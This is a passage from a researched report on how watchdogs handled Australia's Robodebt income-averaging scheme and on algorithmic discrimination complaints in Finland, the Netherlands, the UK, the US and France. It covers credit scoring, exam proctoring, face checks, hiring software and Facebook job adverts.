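The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme dates the first pilot to April 2015. Human Services began a limited online release in July 2016, and from September it sent 20,000 letters a week. The government had expected the budget package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it from this measure.

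In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to some 381,000 people, and it cancelled another A$1.751 billion that it had not collected. It had claimed about A$2.5 billion through debts based wholly or partly on averaging, and recovered about 30 per cent of it. Bill Shorten, the minister for government services, put the number of victims at 433,000 (The New Daily, 2023), which probably includes people who received a demand but never paid. Some recipients had been overpaid, but nobody knows how much of the A$2.5 billion was owed, because the department had not obtained the evidence needed to work it out.

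### What the Ombudsman asked for and what arrived

The first warnings came from inside the government. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at Social Services advised that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income, so averaging income was inconsistent with it. The department's policy staff agreed. In February 2015, a briefing to ministers stated that the measure would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary.

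A second, public warning came in December 2016 and January 2017, when newspapers reported many cases of people with plainly wrong debts. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, also wrote to the minister explaining the error in averaging. The Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and key issues* reports that the Ombudsman received a large volume of complaints, which led to its inquiry. Complaints were a better signal here than in the Netherlands because people who received the letters could often see the error. Those who had been out of work for half a year, for example, knew they had not earned a steady wage.

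The best account of the inquiry is the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), which reproduces many of the emails. On 22 December 2016 an Ombudsman investigator asked Human Services for its ministerial briefings and for documents on how the new system might affect the accuracy of debts. At a demonstration on 6 January, officials said they had only automated the calculation and had not changed the method. Louise Macleod, the acting senior assistant Ombudsman, noted that the department was to send the legal provision it believed allowed averaging. She had therefore identified the key question, whether the law allowed averaging, before the office formally announced an own-initiative investigation on 11 January.

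Officials from Social Services met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January. They had circulated the 2014 legal advice among themselves the day before but did not mention it at the meeting. The same day, one of them telephoned Anne Pulford, a lawyer who had worked on that advice, about a new opinion on a narrower question, whether the department could use averaging as a "last resort" when a recipient had supplied nothing better. Pulford answered yes on 24 January, on what she called a general basis, and cited no statute or case. The royal commission later found that pressure from the official had influenced her, and that the last-resort distinction made no legal difference.

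On 19 February Macleod asked Social Services for any legal advice on averaging, past or present. Pulford and her manager told colleagues that the request included the 2014 advice. Staff prepared a reply with the 2014 advice and the new advice attached, but the version that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, cleared on 23 February contained only the new advice.

Macleod noticed the gap the next day. Human Services had already given her the 2015 briefing, and she quoted its line about new legislation to Social Services and asked for the advice behind it. On 1 March, Social Services sent her both opinions with a covering explanation. It claimed that Human Services had adjusted the proposal after hearing Social Services' concerns, so that recipients could now correct the data before a debt arose. This was false, since the original proposal had already given recipients that chance.

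Human Services also held material back. It gave the Ombudsman advice about letters and online processes but not two internal opinions on averaging, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023), a digest of the royal commission's findings. The acting head of Human Services had also asked his own lawyers in early January whether averaging was lawful. The royal commission found that the department's secretary, Kathryn Campbell, stopped that work because she feared the Ombudsman would learn the answer. When lawyers at the commission's hearings showed Macleod documents she had never seen, she said the department had not taken part in good faith, The New Daily (2023) reported.

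### How the departments shaped the report

On 30 January Macleod sent Human Services an outline of the report and invited comments. Within hours the manager who dealt with the Ombudsman told colleagues they had an opportunity "to effectively co-write the report". He thought the office was so short of time that it would copy and paste the department's wording wherever the two sides roughly agreed. Another senior official wrote that the aim of the next meeting was to "take out problem areas", particularly the sections on accuracy and fairness.

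The Ombudsman's office had to give the department a chance to respond before criticising it. But the office invited comments on the report's outline before it had finished gathering evidence, so the department could influence which subjects the report covered as well as correct factual errors.

In March the Ombudsman sent a full draft to the secretary of Social Services, Finn Pratt. Pratt signed a reply, drafted by his staff, asserting that the scheme operated in line with the legislation. He did not know about the 2014 advice and did not check. The Ombudsman gave his assurance a lot of weight and printed the letter as an appendix.

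The Ombudsman's report, published on 10 April 2017, criticised the letters, the website and the treatment of vulnerable people. It made eight recommendations, all of which Human Services accepted. The Ombudsman wrote that the system could calculate a debt accurately if the person collected their income records and entered them properly. He was also satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department at the time.

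The first statement is true of the woman in the example, because the system would show that she owed nothing if she could find her payslips. The second is accurate only in a very narrow sense. Without the payslips, the department had only an annual total, and although it calculated correctly from that total, she did not owe the resulting debt.

Human Services had paused the online system in January to make improvements and resumed it after the Ombudsman's report appeared. Ministers and officials then cited the report to journalists, welfare groups, academics and a Senate committee as proof that Robodebt was lawful.

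### Why the report left out the law

Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman from January to April 2017, made the final decision to publish the report without a passage from a draft that had raised the question of whether the scheme was legal. He told the royal commission that his staff were concerned but "couldn't land a crisp, contrary view", so he chose not to comment, The Canberra Times reported.

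Deception explains part of this. The royal commission concluded that the two departments had "acted to deceive" the office, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Wilson had intentionally misled it. If Social Services had produced the 2014 advice at the first meeting and told the truth about it, the staff could probably have reached a firm view in January. But Glenn's office had the advice for almost six weeks before it published its report. His staff could see that the two opinions conflicted, and they did not find the department's explanation convincing. The royal commission counted at least seven reasons for Glenn to doubt that the scheme was lawful.

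Weak powers explain less of the inquiry's failure. Pulford had reminded her colleagues that the Ombudsman was only asking informally, and could serve a formal notice that left very few grounds for refusal. Glenn could have paid for outside legal advice or formally recommended that Human Services obtain it. He could also have used the tribunal that reviews welfare decisions. According to The New Daily (2023), he told the royal commission that he should have referred the department there. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a statutory duty on officials to assist the Ombudsman, and a further power to obtain information. A duty to assist would have helped with the two missing Human Services opinions, because an investigator cannot ask for a document by name without knowing that it exists, but it would not have restored the deleted passage.

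In the subtitle of *The Ombudsman and Robodebt*, law professor Matthew Groves (2025) asks whether the failure was regulatory capture, in which a watchdog comes to serve the interests of the body it is supposed to watch. The emails about co-writing the report give this some support, but the staff's behaviour counts against it. Macleod kept asking for legal advice after each evasive answer, and later said that she "felt like a failure" because she had not convinced her superiors. The evidence better fits a less sinister explanation, that an acting head and a rushed office deferred too much to the departments.

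Groves agrees that the Ombudsman deserved strong criticism, but questions whether staying silent about the law was a mistake the office was entitled to make. There is a reasonable case that it was, because only a court can settle what a statute means, and Glenn had conflicting legal opinions, the more recent of which favoured the scheme. A wrong public accusation would have damaged the office. But the Ombudsman's statute allows a report to conclude that an action appears to have been contrary to law, so he did not need a definite view of the law. He also vouched for the accuracy of the debts, which he had no good basis for doing if he could not tell whether averaging was a lawful way to calculate them. The royal commission concluded that the inquiry "did more harm than good".

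### Two later inquiries

In 2018 the Ombudsman's office raised the legality of averaging again while following up its recommendations. Human Services replied that averages were the best available evidence, and that it used them only when recipients had not provided information when given the opportunity. It then persuaded the office not to mention the issue in its April 2019 report. In that report, the office found significant progress and asked for clearer letters about penalties and averaged income. In March 2019, the government's solicitors had advised Human Services that averaging could not establish the debt of a woman who was then suing it.

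The office opened a third inquiry in February 2020, after averaging had ended. Its report, which barnoldlaw (2021) reprinted in part, examined how the department identified and refunded the debts. The Ombudsman again left lawfulness out of the inquiry, this time to avoid interfering with court proceedings. He found that the department had not recorded which debts relied on averaging, which made it harder to work out whom to repay. He thought the department should have paused recovery of all the scheme's debts in November 2019 while it sorted them.

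### Tribunal rulings, one debt at a time

People with a Robodebt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could re-examine the evidence and replace the department's decision. On 8 March 2017, a month before the Ombudsman's first report, tribunal member Terry Carney, an emeritus professor of law, decided the case of a woman whom Centrelink was pursuing for A$7,452. She had not worked for parts of the period. Carney held that Centrelink had to prove the debt and that averaged income was not proof. At most, the mismatch gave the department grounds to make further enquiries.

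A Human Services lawyer reviewed Carney's decision on 24 March and recommended against an appeal. He ticked boxes to indicate that it contained no error of law and involved no important legal or policy principle. These answers are hard to reconcile, because if Carney had made no legal error, averaging alone could not prove a debt, and that principle affected about a hundred thousand people. According to a later summary of the case, the tribunal's upper tier "would not decide differently", so the department evidently expected to lose an appeal.

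The department therefore obeyed the ruling for that one woman and kept averaging for everyone else. A lower-tier decision settled only the case before it, and the tribunal did not publish such decisions, so others with the same problem could not find out about it. An appeal would have gone to the upper tier, where the outcome would have been public. The royal commission found, in a passage quoted by The Canberra Times, that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" in the rulings. Yet the law required Social Services to apply policy with due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, and the departments' own arrangements required Human Services to refer important decisions to Social Services.

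Officials noticed the pattern as it emerged, and by 19 April they were compiling a list of ten online-system debts that the tribunal had overturned. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the appeals branch, told colleagues that "if we aren't appealing then we are accepting the decision is correct". The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports her admission that she had never read Carney's ruling. The ten losses amounted to roughly one for every 10,000 of the 99,404 people who already had averaged debts by January, and they cost the department little.

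Carney was not the first member to rule this way. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the tribunal had been overturning debts that involved averaging since 2016, but its members did not all agree. A departmental briefing from January 2017 cited one decision that Centrelink could not raise a debt without evidence of fortnightly earnings, and another that found averaging acceptable in some cases where payroll records were unavailable. The Ombudsman's 2021 report also mentions debts that the tribunal had upheld on the basis of averaging. These differences were a further reason to take the question to a higher tier. *Learning from merits review*, a Commonwealth Ombudsman guide for agencies, quotes a 2021 Federal Court judgment in which the court considered that the government could have avoided the hardship if it had heeded the tribunal or appealed.

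### Privacy and human rights regulators

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner enforces privacy law and publishes guidelines on data matching. Human Services said in February 2017 that it ran the income match under those guidelines. According to iTnews headlines, the office began auditing the scheme in August 2017, eight months after the wave of bad publicity. Australian privacy law requires agencies to take reasonable steps to ensure that the personal information they use is accurate, so the commissioner arguably could have challenged averaging itself, since it produced invented fortnightly wages. The professional association IAPP draws one of its privacy lessons from a different issue, when agencies should destroy the data they exchange. The royal commission named the Information Commissioner's office among the checks that had failed to hinder the scheme, and recommended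 that the government get legal advice on whether the data exchanges with the tax office were lawful.

That list of failed checks, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), does not include the Australian Human Rights Commission. The commission, Australia's national human rights institution, also takes complaints under federal discrimination law and tries to settle them by conciliation. Receiving welfare is not a ground of discrimination under that law, and the averaging rule applied to people of every background. A disabled recipient might have argued that having to find old payslips and enter them online put them at a particular disadvantage. Such a complaint could have won them more help or time, but it would probably not have changed the rule.

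The commission can also inquire into any federal practice that may breach human rights, whether or not it involves discrimination. Under this power it mainly applies rights from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The right to social security is in a different covenant, which the commission's statute leaves out. A case against Robodebt would therefore have had to rest on something like arbitrary interference with privacy, and the commission could then only have reported to the Attorney-General and recommended a remedy. It instead covered automated decisions in a general project on human rights and technology, which it opened in 2018 and finished in 2021, after income averaging had ended. Its absence is easier to excuse than the Dutch Institute's, whose core work was on discrimination. Still, hundreds of thousands of people were receiving demands for money that had no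 legal basis, and the commission could have publicly asked the government what law allowed them.

### The court case that ended averaging

On 20 July 2017 the barrister Peter Hanks gave the main lecture at a national conference on administrative law. He argued that the scheme was probably inconsistent with the statute, criticised the Ombudsman for not asking whether it was, and suggested that someone should test it in the Federal Court. Human Services had registered nine officers for the conference, and one of its lawyers emailed headquarters a running commentary on the speech. Before the conference, an official had suggested telephoning the Ombudsman, whose staff were due to speak, to discourage "further negativity".

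It took until 2019 for two women to bring the question to the Federal Court, with the help of legal aid lawyers in Victoria. By then the departments had collected several legal opinions:

| Date | Source of the opinion | Could averaging alone prove a debt? | What the departments did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' in-house lawyers | No | Left it out of the Cabinet proposal |
| January 2017 | Social Services' in-house lawyer | Yes, as a last resort | Gave it to the Ombudsman |
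| March 2017 | Tribunal member Terry Carney | No | Complied in that case only |
| August 2018 | Clayton Utz, a law firm, in draft | No | Never had it finalised |
| March 2019 | Australian Government Solicitor, on the first court case | No | Recalculated the debt, but continued averaging |
| September 2019 | Solicitor-General | No | Ended averaging two months later |

The first case was Masterton. After the warning from its solicitors, Human Services could have defended averaging and obtained a ruling. Instead, it recalculated Masterton's debt from other evidence, arrived at zero and hoped that the case would end. It had used the same tactic with the tribunal, but this time the solicitors also recommended asking the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser on such questions. He advised in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without evidence that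 the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period the employer reported.

That advice led the government to settle the second case, Amato. On 19 November 2019 the minister announced that the department would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. Recipients launched a class action the same day, and it brought refunds and a settlement in 2020. On 27 November 2019 the Federal Court made orders in *Amato v Commonwealth* that both sides had agreed to. It declared that averaged tax office income could not satisfy a decision-maker that Ms Amato owed a debt under the Social Security Act.

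The practice lasted 55 months from the first pilot in April 2015. The first warning came several months before the pilot. The tribunal was already overturning debts that involved averaging in 2016, within 20 months of the pilot's start, and Carney's ruling came after 23 months. The court's declaration concerned one woman's debt. Carney's decision had also concerned a single debt and rested on much the same point about evidence, but by the time of the declaration the government had already accepted that the point applied to everyone.

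## 2018 to 2025: complaints about algorithms before equality bodies

Terry Carney's ruling on Robodebt helped one woman and left income averaging in place for everyone else. Equality bodies face the same difficulty with complaints about algorithms, because each complaint is about one decision, while any discrimination lies in how the system treats thousands of people. A few such complaints still reached a published outcome between 2018 and 2025, in Finland, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States and France.

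### A Finnish credit score built from group statistics

In July 2015 a man in his thirties from a sparsely populated part of Finland tried to buy building materials online on credit. The finance company Svea Ekonomi refused him, although he had no record of missed payments. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, when he asked why, the company first replied that it did not have to give reasons, and then that a scoring service had rated him using statistical methods.

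He complained to the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, Kirsi Pimiä, whose office is an equality body. His only evidence was the company's explanation. The Finnish news service MTV Uutiset reported that he believed the company had turned him down because people in his area were statistically more likely not to pay. Pimiä's office investigated for more than a year and failed to broker a settlement. In February 2017 it took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal, which can ban a practice and enforce the ban with a fine.

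The score used the man's gender, age and mother tongue as well as his place of residence. The scoring service had used population data to work out what share of each group had a bad credit record, and it gave fewer points to groups with a higher share. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers got fewer than Swedish speakers. Svea Ekonomi did not ask about his income. It would have given him the credit if he had been a woman or if his first language had been Swedish.

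Suppose 8 per cent of men and 5 per cent of women have a bad credit record. A score built on those figures marks down every man, including the 92 per cent with a clean record. A lender that asked about salary and debts could tell many of these men apart.

This case was unusually easy to prove for one about an algorithm, because the protected characteristics were inputs to the score. Nobody had to compare thousands of decisions or argue about proxies. Once the Ombudsman had the list of inputs, the company had to justify them. It argued that lenders are legally expected to check creditworthiness and that its method was proportionate. The tribunal accepted the aim of checking creditworthiness, but held that a lender has to assess the applicant's own payment history, income and assets, and may not decide solely on the behaviour of people who resemble the applicant. It allowed that age might be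 relevant for young applicants with little credit history. The company had offered no evidence that an address indicates anything about an individual's ability to repay.

The tribunal ruled on 21 March 2018 (European Data Protection Board, *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*), 32 months after the refusal. It banned the method, gave the company six months to comply and set a €100,000 fine, payable only if the company disobeyed. Pasi Väre, the company's country manager, objected that no outside body could set its lending criteria and announced an appeal, but the company never filed one. In 2019 Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman, a separate office, ordered Svea Ekonomi to change how it processed applicants' data and to explain the logic of its automated decisions to a complainant.

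The ban applied to only one lender, but Väre told MTV Uutiset that others very commonly used the same kind of scoring. Pimiä agreed in a statement on Equinet's website, called the ruling the first legal decision on discrimination in automated lending, and planned to examine other consumer lenders. One man's complaint had uncovered what both sides described as an industry practice, but the Ombudsman would have had to start again with each of the other companies.

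### The student and the exam software

Robin Pocornie was studying for a master's degree in bioinformatics at the Vrije Universiteit (VU) in Amsterdam in 2020–21, when the pandemic moved exams to students' homes. The university used a program called Proctorio to prevent cheating. It used face detection, which checks whether a face is present in the webcam picture, a simpler task than recognising whose face it is. Pocornie kept getting messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark". The software also logged her out during exams, and she had to log in again. She took exams with a lamp shining in her face, and suspected that the software had trouble with her dark skin.

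She complained to the university, which consulted the supplier and then denied any discrimination. The supplier had pointed to a favourable study by an outside firm. The education minister indicated in an answer to the Tweede Kamer in September 2022 that the university was relying on this study, which was confidential. By then Pocornie had gone to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, with support from the Racism and Technology Center, a Dutch campaign group.

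Pocornie could not inspect the software. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights therefore followed the case law of the Court of Justice of the European Union, under which a person with no effective way to check a system may rely on more general data. According to its press release *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (9 December 2022), the Institute found a presumption of discrimination because both sides agreed that the software had inconvenienced Pocornie several times, and because academic research indicated that face detection generally performs worse on people with darker skin. The burden of proof then moved to the university.

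The university's evidence at that stage had two gaps. The Institute could not check the external study because nobody outside the supplier could read it. The university had also reported from its own log data that Pocornie had not had exceptional trouble, but it had not properly compared her with other students. Erasmus Magazine (2022), a Rotterdam university publication, reported that other students' login times were missing. The Institute gave the university ten weeks to provide better evidence.

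In its final ruling ten months later, on 17 October 2023, the Institute found that the university's use of the software had not been discriminatory. The university had now shown that Pocornie did not have more problems in her exams than other students. In one exam she had taken longer to get through the checks and had needed a restart, but the Institute attributed this to other causes, such as a poor internet connection or her glasses, according to Times Higher Education's *University’s use of online proctor in exams ‘not discriminatory’* (2023). The research on face detection was still valid. It had been enough to raise a suspicion in December, when the university's logs were incomplete, but it could not outweigh a direct comparison of her exams with other students'.

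That comparison answers only a narrow question, however. Suppose 500 students sit an exam and 40 of them have dark skin. If the software gives trouble to 25 per cent of the dark-skinned students and 10 per cent of the others, 10 dark-skinned and 46 light-skinned students have trouble. The university can truthfully tell each of the 10 that dozens of others had the same problem, although the software fails dark-skinned students two and a half times as often. Even without the bias, 4 of the 10 would have had trouble, so with no other information about one of these students, the chance that the bias caused her problem is 60 per cent. Evidence that she had a weak connection or wore glasses could easily bring that chance below 50 per cent.

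So the Institute could have been right about Pocornie even if the software was biased. It said itself that Proctorio or similar software might discriminate in another situation. To find out, someone would have had to compare error rates by skin colour, but universities do not normally record skin colour. The Institute could have organised a test with volunteers, or used its power to investigate systematic discrimination on its own initiative. Naomi Appelman, who chairs the Racism and Technology Center, said the case showed how difficult it is to prove legally that an algorithm discriminates.

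The Institute did not blame the university for using the software without testing it first. *VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint*, an article in the university's independent newspaper Ad Valvas, reports that the Institute took into account the pressure of the pandemic and the university's reliance on information from Proctorio. That seems reasonable in an emergency, but as a general standard it would give organisations little reason to test what they buy, because they could rely on the supplier's assurances.

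Pocornie did win on the handling of her complaint. The university had taken seven months to start dealing with it, and the Institute attributed the delay to racial discrimination. The university's student ombudsman had declined to take up the complaint. According to NL Times' *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color* (2023), the ombudsman should have told her where to go instead. The ruling was not binding, but VU Amsterdam apologised and said it would review its complaints procedures.

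In 2023 the makers of Breeze, a Dutch dating app, asked the Institute to assess their own matching algorithm. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2024) reports that the Institute accepted the assumptions in the company's request and concluded that the algorithm showed the profiles of non-white users less often. The Institute called this indirect discrimination but did not decide whether Breeze could justify it. Nobody had to prove the pattern, because the company held the data and had raised the matter itself, which few companies are likely to do.

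### The Uber Eats courier's selfies

Pa Edrissa Manjang began delivering food for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. To work, couriers had to take selfies in the app for facial recognition software to check. Manjang, who is black, had repeated difficulties with these checks, and in 2021 he lost access to the app. That October he brought a claim for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation to an employment tribunal.

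The App Drivers and Couriers Union and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality body, funded the Uber Eats courier's private claim, according to the EHRC's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*. The EHRC did not judge the case or obtain the company's records itself.

Manjang knew how often the checks had failed for him, but not how often they failed for black couriers in general or who at Uber Eats had looked at his photographs. According to the trade news site Biometric Update, some of this came out during the case, and he applied to amend his claim three times as the company disclosed more about its process. Uber Eats said that people reviewed the software's results, but Manjang said that nobody had reviewed his.

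He could cite research, but only with some caution. Mezei and Träger, in *The Digital Equality Turn in the EU*, connect his claim to a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found that commercial software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph had error rates of 20.8 to 34.7 per cent for black women. Matching a courier's selfie to a stored picture is a different task, and its error rates could be much lower, or unequal in a different way. A tribunal would have needed figures for the system that Uber Eats used.

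Uber Eats tried to end the case early, arguing that an element of human error, unconnected with race, was behind what had happened. *Uber Eats settles driver's facial recognition discrimination claim* (Moss, 2024) reports that a judge refused to strike out the claim after a hearing in May 2022 and largely confirmed that decision in September 2023. The tribunal had scheduled the final hearing for November 2024, but the case ended in March 2024, 29 months after Manjang filed the claim, when the company paid him an undisclosed sum.

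Uber Eats had by then restored his account, and he went on working there. The company still denied that automated face verification had caused him to lose access, The Independent reported in *Uber Eats driver wins payout over discriminatory facial recognition checks*. The law firm BCLP (2024) observed that no tribunal had tested whether the software was racially biased, so the word "discriminatory" in that headline goes further than the outcome supports.

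The settlement was a good result for Manjang, and nobody could fairly have asked him to hold out for a ruling that would help others. But it did much less for other couriers, and the union was still collecting reports from people who had lost their accounts after a failed face check. The EHRC also has a legal power to investigate companies it suspects of breaking equality law, and could have used it to ask for the face-check failure rates of all couriers, whatever Manjang decided about his own claim.

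### iTutorGroup and the American retreat

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces US federal law against discrimination at work and can sue employers for back pay on behalf of the people they rejected. In May 2022 it sued iTutorGroup, a company that hired people in the United States to teach students in China online. According to the EEOC, the recruitment software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright reports that the software turned away 200 qualified applicants.

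One rejected applicant worked out the reason in 2020. According to the EEOC's lawsuit, she had applied with her real date of birth and been rejected, then applied again with a later date and otherwise identical details, and the company offered her an interview. Because she had changed only her date of birth, she had good evidence that it explained the different result. Few people can test a decision about themselves this way, and a benefit claimant who tried it would be committing fraud.

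The two sides filed a settlement in August 2023, and the court approved it on 8 September, 42 months after the first rejections. iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay US$365,000, or about US$1,800 for each of the 200 applicants. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, it also had to invite the applicants it had rejected in March and April 2020 to apply again. The company had stopped hiring tutors in the United States by then, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases, so the settlement's ban on asking for a date of birth before a job offer would matter only if it resumed hiring there.

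Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Settles First-of-Its-Kind AI Bias in Hiring Lawsuit* (2023) described the case as the agency's first lawsuit over AI discrimination in hiring. According to the EEOC, however, the software applied two fixed age limits that someone had deliberately entered. A case about unintended bias in a model would have been much harder.

Disparate impact in American law is close to indirect discrimination in Europe. In an April 2025 executive order, President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases the lowest possible priority, and that September the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that rested on disparate impact alone. Workers can still sue on this ground because Congress wrote it into the main statute on job discrimination.

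The policy change would not stop the EEOC from bringing another case like iTutorGroup, its first over AI in hiring, because the age limits there were intentional. It does matter when a learned model ranks applications by how closely they resemble those of past successful employees. If most of those employees were young, the model may mark down people who graduated long ago, even though nobody has entered an age. A rejected applicant sees only an email, while the evidence is in the employer's records of everyone who applied. The EEOC can demand those records, but it will not do so for a complaint it closes at the start, and an individual usually gets them only after suing. The change therefore removes an investigator from the cases where complainants are least able to investigate for themselves.

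### Testing Facebook's job adverts

If Facebook shows an advert for a mechanic's job mainly to men, the women who don't see it get no sign that they missed it, so they can't complain. Campaigners uncovered this pattern by placing adverts themselves.

An advertiser on Facebook chooses a permitted audience, such as all adults in the Netherlands, then competes with other advertisers in an automatic auction for each opportunity to show someone an advert. Meta, which owns Facebook, also uses an algorithm to estimate which members of the permitted audience are likely to respond, and it favours those people. In a test, the campaigners place adverts for different jobs with the same settings and the same audience, unrestricted by gender. Facebook then gives them, as it gives any advertiser, a breakdown of who saw each advert. Because they did not ask for more men or more women, any gender difference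 must have arisen after they made their choices.

A skewed audience for one advert would not show that the platform caused the skew, because more men than women may have been online that week, or clothes shops may have been bidding heavily for women's attention and made women more expensive to reach. Suppose an advert for mechanics reaches 9,000 men and 1,000 women, and an advert for nursery teachers, run at the same time, reaches 2,000 men and 8,000 women. The odds that a viewer is a man are 9 to 1 for the first advert and 1 to 4 for the second, which gives an odds ratio of 36. If outside conditions doubled the odds of reaching a man for both adverts, the ratio would still be 36. The comparison removes whatever affects both adverts equally and leaves the platform's response to their content.

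The advertiser chooses the words and picture, so a careful tester avoids an image that would itself attract one gender. Even then, a test cannot show how the algorithm works. The algorithm may have learned that men click on mechanics' adverts more often. This would not clear the platform, because a company can commit indirect discrimination without meaning to, as *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) explains for shop prices. But the platform might use it as part of an argument that the practice has a legitimate aim.

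Global Witness, a campaign group based in England, used tests of Facebook's job adverts to bring complaints in two countries in 2023. In the Netherlands it worked with the Clara Wichmann Foundation, which promotes women's rights. On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta Platforms Ireland had indirectly discriminated by gender in showing job adverts to Dutch users, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. The Institute found that Facebook showed "typically female professions" mainly to women. It held that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm, according to Dotto's CNN report *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (2025).

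Meta could hardly argue that such an adjustment was impossible, because it had agreed to a similar one in 2022. To settle a US Justice Department lawsuit over housing adverts, it agreed to build a system that makes the people who see an advert more closely match the audience the advertiser chose.

In France, Global Witness and two women's organisations, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, complained jointly, according to Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*. The Défenseur des droits, France's ombudsman and equality body, reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025. Meta publicly rejected the French decision on 4 November, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Neither body can itself order Meta to change its algorithm, and neither can award money to women who did not see the adverts.

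These were the only cases of the period in which complainants brought evidence of a pattern rather than a single bad experience. They could gather it because the platform sells access to anyone and reports the results. Campaigners cannot test a welfare agency's fraud model or an employer's private recruitment software this way because they cannot buy large numbers of decisions from those systems.

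### Few cases, and two ways to read them

The five dates are harder to fill in for these cases than for the Dutch and Australian scandals, partly because two of the cases ended without any finding:

| Case | Harm began | First alarm | Official finding | Practice stopped | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish credit score | By July 2015 | Complaint by the refused applicant | March 2018 | Tribunal allowed six months from its ruling | Ban, with a conditional fine of €100,000 |
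| Dutch exam software | 2020–21 | The student's complaint to her university | October 2023: no discrimination by the software, but discrimination in handling the complaint | University said it would reconsider remote exams | Apology |
| Uber Eats face checks | By 2021 | The courier's difficulties; claim filed October 2021 | None | Company restored the courier's account | Undisclosed sum, March 2024 |
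| iTutorGroup age limits | March 2020 | 2020, a rejected applicant | None; court approved a settlement in September 2023 | By September 2023, when US hiring had ended | US$365,000 for the applicants |
| Facebook job adverts | Unknown | Campaigners' tests; complaints in 2023 | February 2025 (Netherlands), October 2025 (France) | Meta rejected the French decision | None that either body could order |

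This list may be short because algorithms seldom discriminate. Some well-known suspicions have not been confirmed. In 2019 several users of Apple's credit card reported that the bank behind it, Goldman Sachs, had given their wives far lower credit limits than their own, although the couples shared their finances. Mezei and Träger use the affair as an example of how opaque credit models are. But New York's financial regulator, which could obtain the bank's lending records, reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. The couples' comparison covered only a few households, while the regulator could check whether the pattern held for women applicants generally.

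The other reading is that the harm exists but almost nobody detects it. *Onderzoek onder werkgevers naar werving- en selectie-algoritmes*, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights' survey of Dutch employers, gives this some support. It found that 96 per cent advertised vacancies through platforms such as LinkedIn and 71 per cent searched for candidates there. About 12 per cent used their own algorithms to select applicants, and the same share used them to assess applicants. Hardly any employers checked these systems for fairness, and few knew that the systems could discriminate. Yet in December 2022, ten years after it opened, the Institute announced that Pocornie was the first person to raise a presumption of algorithmic discrimination. Since almost every employer used such systems, one successful presumption in a decade is very few, even if nearly all the systems were fair.

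People also rarely report discrimination of any kind. In a 2022 debate in the Eerste Kamer, the upper house of the Dutch parliament, a senator discussing a parliamentary inquiry said that more than a quarter of people in the Netherlands experience discrimination and report only a very small part of it. These figures cover only discrimination that people noticed.

The number of cases does not show how much harm there is. Five published cases would imply about 25 discriminatory systems if one in five such systems led to a published case, but 5,000 if only one in a thousand did. Nobody knows the rate, but it is probably low, given what had to happen in each of these cases before anyone learned of the problem. The Finnish lender told the applicant that a statistical score had decided his case. Pocornie and Manjang saw error messages or failed checks and had an organisation's support, and the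 iTutorGroup applicant thought of applying twice.

Equality bodies' experience suggests that complaints work best for finding crude systems whose discrimination is obvious to the person affected. They are worst at finding a small, steady disadvantage, such as a ranking that puts women a few places lower, which could affect far more people. The low number of cases probably reflects low detection, but that does not mean most systems discriminate. All of the systems here came to attention because somebody already suspected them, so the share found to be discriminatory is a poor guide to other systems. To estimate the share among all systems, an equality body would have to pick systems at random and demand the records for each, including from organisations it had never received a complaint about.

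## Netherlands, 2021 to 2026: the statistical test for discrimination and its results

In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights opened an own-initiative investigation into the benefits department, which it had not done during the childcare benefits affair. It demanded the department's records on every recipient and counted how often the department had checked and penalised parents of foreign descent and parents of Dutch descent.

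### Complaints without proof

The first parents complained to the Institute in December 2020. Several dozen eventually did, partly because the state secretary for finance had called on people who suspected discrimination to go there. They thought the department had treated them harshly because of their origin, but they had almost no way to prove it. The department's letters did not mention how it chose whom to check. Some parents had seen their files, which usually showed that a check had found errors but not what had prompted it. A judge hearing an appeal would look mainly at the written reasons for the decision, according to *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?*, a summary the Institute published under its Dutch name, College voor de Rechten van de Mens.

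Statistics about the whole department could help all the complainants. Under European case law, figures showing that a practice disadvantages one group considerably more than others can shift the burden of proof in every case a member of that group brings. The Institute decided in spring 2021 to produce the figures itself. The Institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens, 2022) reported them in *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten*, a preliminary study ahead of its rulings on the complaints.

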